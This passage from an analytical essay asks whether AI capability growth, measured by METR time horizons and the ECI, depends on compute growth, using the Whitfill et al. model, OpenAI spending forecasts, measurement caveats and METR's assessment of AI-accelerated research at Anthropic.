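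The model also multiplies A by C, which leaves out scale-dependent algorithms. If these are common, slower growth in training compute would slow efficiency gains even if labs had plenty of staff, and the answer would be closer to the top row.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If s is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for models of different sizes from one family, which share the same algorithms. The slope should also be the same for every family.

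Whitfill and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same text, which was too little for the biggest one. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the amount that would have produced the same loss under the best split between parameters and text, which raised the share explained to 94.9%.

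That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude, but the test is weaker than the fit suggests. The thirty points come from two model families and include the same few models several times. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR normally does. More importantly, the test holds algorithms constant, so it can't show what makes them improve and provides no evidence that efficiency depends on experimental compute alone.

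The slope also implies that efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, close to the usual estimate of threefold. However, the confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement means little. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their evidence decisive either.

### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on the compute spending that OpenAI projected in 2025, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the usual rate. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stays on trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

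Slower compute growth delays a milestone more when the AI must be 80% reliable rather than 50%, because more of the progress happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose that time horizons double every four months, and that a year from now compute growth halves and each doubling starts to take eight months. A milestone five doublings away at 50% reliability slips by 8 months, from 20 to 28. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, a gap of 3.4 doublings. Adding that gap puts the same milestone at 80% reliability 8.4 doublings away, so it slips by 21 months, from 34 to 55.

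Some of the Llama and Qwen results suggest that s falls as compute increases. Fitting a curve that allows for this raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The curve bends only slightly, and 30 data points are too few to tell whether the bend is real.

### Time horizons sped up, but compute didn't

The forecast started from a trend of time horizons doubling every seven months. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6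 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

Progress on the ECI has also accelerated. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points. A gain of 15 points a year therefore corresponds to about three doublings a year, or one every four months.

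If time horizons are proportional to compute, compute growth should have sped up about as much as time horizon growth. Under Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, doubling time horizons every seven months requires total research and development compute to grow 3.8-fold a year. Doubling them every four months requires more than 10-fold growth, and doubling them every 3.6 months requires about 14-fold growth.

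No public data shows compute growing nearly that fast. By OpenAI's figures, its computing capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, which is about fourfold growth in computation each year after accounting for more efficient chips. Its spending on research and training compute less than doubled in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, which buys a little over five times as much compute because chips keep getting cheaper. World sales of AI chips grew faster in 2023 than they have since. Estimates of training compute for recent models are poor, but they would have to be very wrong for growth to have been that fast.

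So the simple form of proportionality has failed since 2024, unless the benchmarks overstate progress. The forecast dates also look too late. If Astra can do one-week tasks at 50% reliability, one-month tasks are only two doublings away. That would take about seven months at the current pace, or 14 if compute growth halved immediately. Even the slower case gives late 2027, well before the original trend's date of 2029.

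Slower compute growth could still delay AI, but the length of the delay now depends on what caused the speed-up. The next table covers the case where time horizons currently double every four months, compute growth halves, and compute alone accounts for the old seven-month trend.

| Cause of the speed-up | Doubling time after compute growth halves | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Something lasting that doesn't need faster compute growth | 5.6 months | 28 months |
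| Something lasting that slows in proportion to compute | 8 months | 40 months |
| A one-time gain that has ended | 14 months | 70 months |

Without a slowdown, five doublings would take 20 months. The first and last rows differ by three and a half years, which is longer than any delay the slowdown causes on its own.

Reinforcement learning is the main candidate for a one-time gain, because the compute used for it can grow faster than total compute only until it makes up a large share of the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January figures, expected the trend to slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. A comment in *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, predicted that the whole effect would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

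The gain already looks bigger than that. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that OpenAI's o1 could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024. Task length then doubled about six times in 21 months to reach a 40-hour work week, while the old trend would have produced three doublings. The three extra doublings would have taken another 21 months at the old pace. Reinforcement learning may still explain much of the gain, but either it contributed more than the comment assumed or something else contributed too.

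### How reliable are the measurements?

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR gives the model many tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to how long the tasks take people. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR (2026) gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

Estimates become very uncertain when a model can complete nearly every task in the test. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a range of 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress at the current pace. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In April 2026, Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. The longer tasks in METR's November update were meant to reduce this uncertainty, and the fast trend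 persisted when they were included.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. When METR changed its test suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The new suite alone shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Other errors shift the level of the trend more than its slope. METR (2026) notes that top engineers would finish the tasks faster than the professionals it hired, and that averaging their times differently would raise the estimated task lengths by about 25%. With a four-month doubling time, a 25% error that applies equally to every model shifts a forecast by less than six weeks. Witkin makes a more basic criticism in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is too small and biased to support conclusions about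 real work.

Some evidence supports his worry about real work. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure.

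A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's, they would be 20 months behind, or 40 months if compute growth halved. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than METR's between June and October, so the gap is widening.

Tasks that need judgement show a similar gap. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Like the ECI, time horizons are therefore mostly evidence about tasks with checkable results.

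### When would a slowdown show?

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* gives one of the starkest forecasts. He calculates that the compute of the best training systems grew 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, while their cost grew 2.35-fold. At that pace, a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he finds barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he doesn't expect anyone to pay unless AI has become far more useful. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, at about 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase, matching the one from 2022 to 2028, would then take until about 2050.

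Compute growth slowing from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year is nearly a fourfold slowdown on a logarithmic scale. If AI progress slowed in strict proportion, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to 15 months. One of Nesov's readers thought that chip factories would keep expanding even without rising investment, and that compute would still grow 1.56-fold a year. By the same calculation, the doubling time would then be about 11 months. Nesov replied that cutting chipmakers' profit margins would save less than three of the 22 years.

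Another reader thought that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers take time to learn how to use a much larger cluster, and they can adapt when their resources stop growing. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the adjustment takes months. At today's pace, a two-year lag leaves room for six more doublings, so a slowdown in 2029 might come too late to delay any milestone that AI was on course to reach by 2031.

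Laboratories can also hide a slowdown for a while. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that laboratories might keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by taking chips from other uses. If those chips came from experiments, the next models would look as good as expected while algorithmic progress was already slowing. Whitfill and colleagues don't account for this because they assume that the share of compute going to each use stays constant.

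METR's measurements up to November 2026 show no slowdown, but on Nesov's dates none would be expected yet.

### Could AI-run research break the link?

The strongest challenge to proportionality is that AI may now be doing enough research to speed up its own development. Whitfill and colleagues excluded this by assumption, but their appendix gives a way to calculate how much research labour would offset slower compute growth. Suppose that research compute grows 3.7-fold a year and research labour 2.3-fold, and then compute growth halves. For time horizons to keep growing at the same pace, labour would have to grow about 9-fold a year if it has two-thirds of the weight in research, and about 70-fold if it has one-third. Companies could never hire people that fast, but AI might supply the labour, at least until it used up the chips needed for experiments.

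METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that something like this has begun. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

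METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

The size of the acceleration is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, according to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026), which would make the later pace look faster. Much of the case for acceleration also depends on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating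 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) accepts the finding but grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) suggested in the spring that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain that jump.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

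These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, experimental compute matters about as much, and AI systems doing research also need chips to run on. If Anthropic has given far more compute to experiments and to running Claude as a researcher, AI could be doing the research while compute still limits how fast it goes.

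If METR's central estimates are right, Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times what it was before October 2025, and AI supplies 80% of the increase, or 0.72 times the old pace. If compute growth halved and AI's contribution didn't change, the pace would fall to 1.3 times the old pace. If AI's contribution halved as well, it would fall to 0.95 times the old pace.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A slowdown in chip purchases that began in 2028 would then come too late to matter. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it has little confidence in this conclusion. But Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout the period METR studied, so we can't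 infer from the acceleration how well AI researchers would do if that growth stopped.
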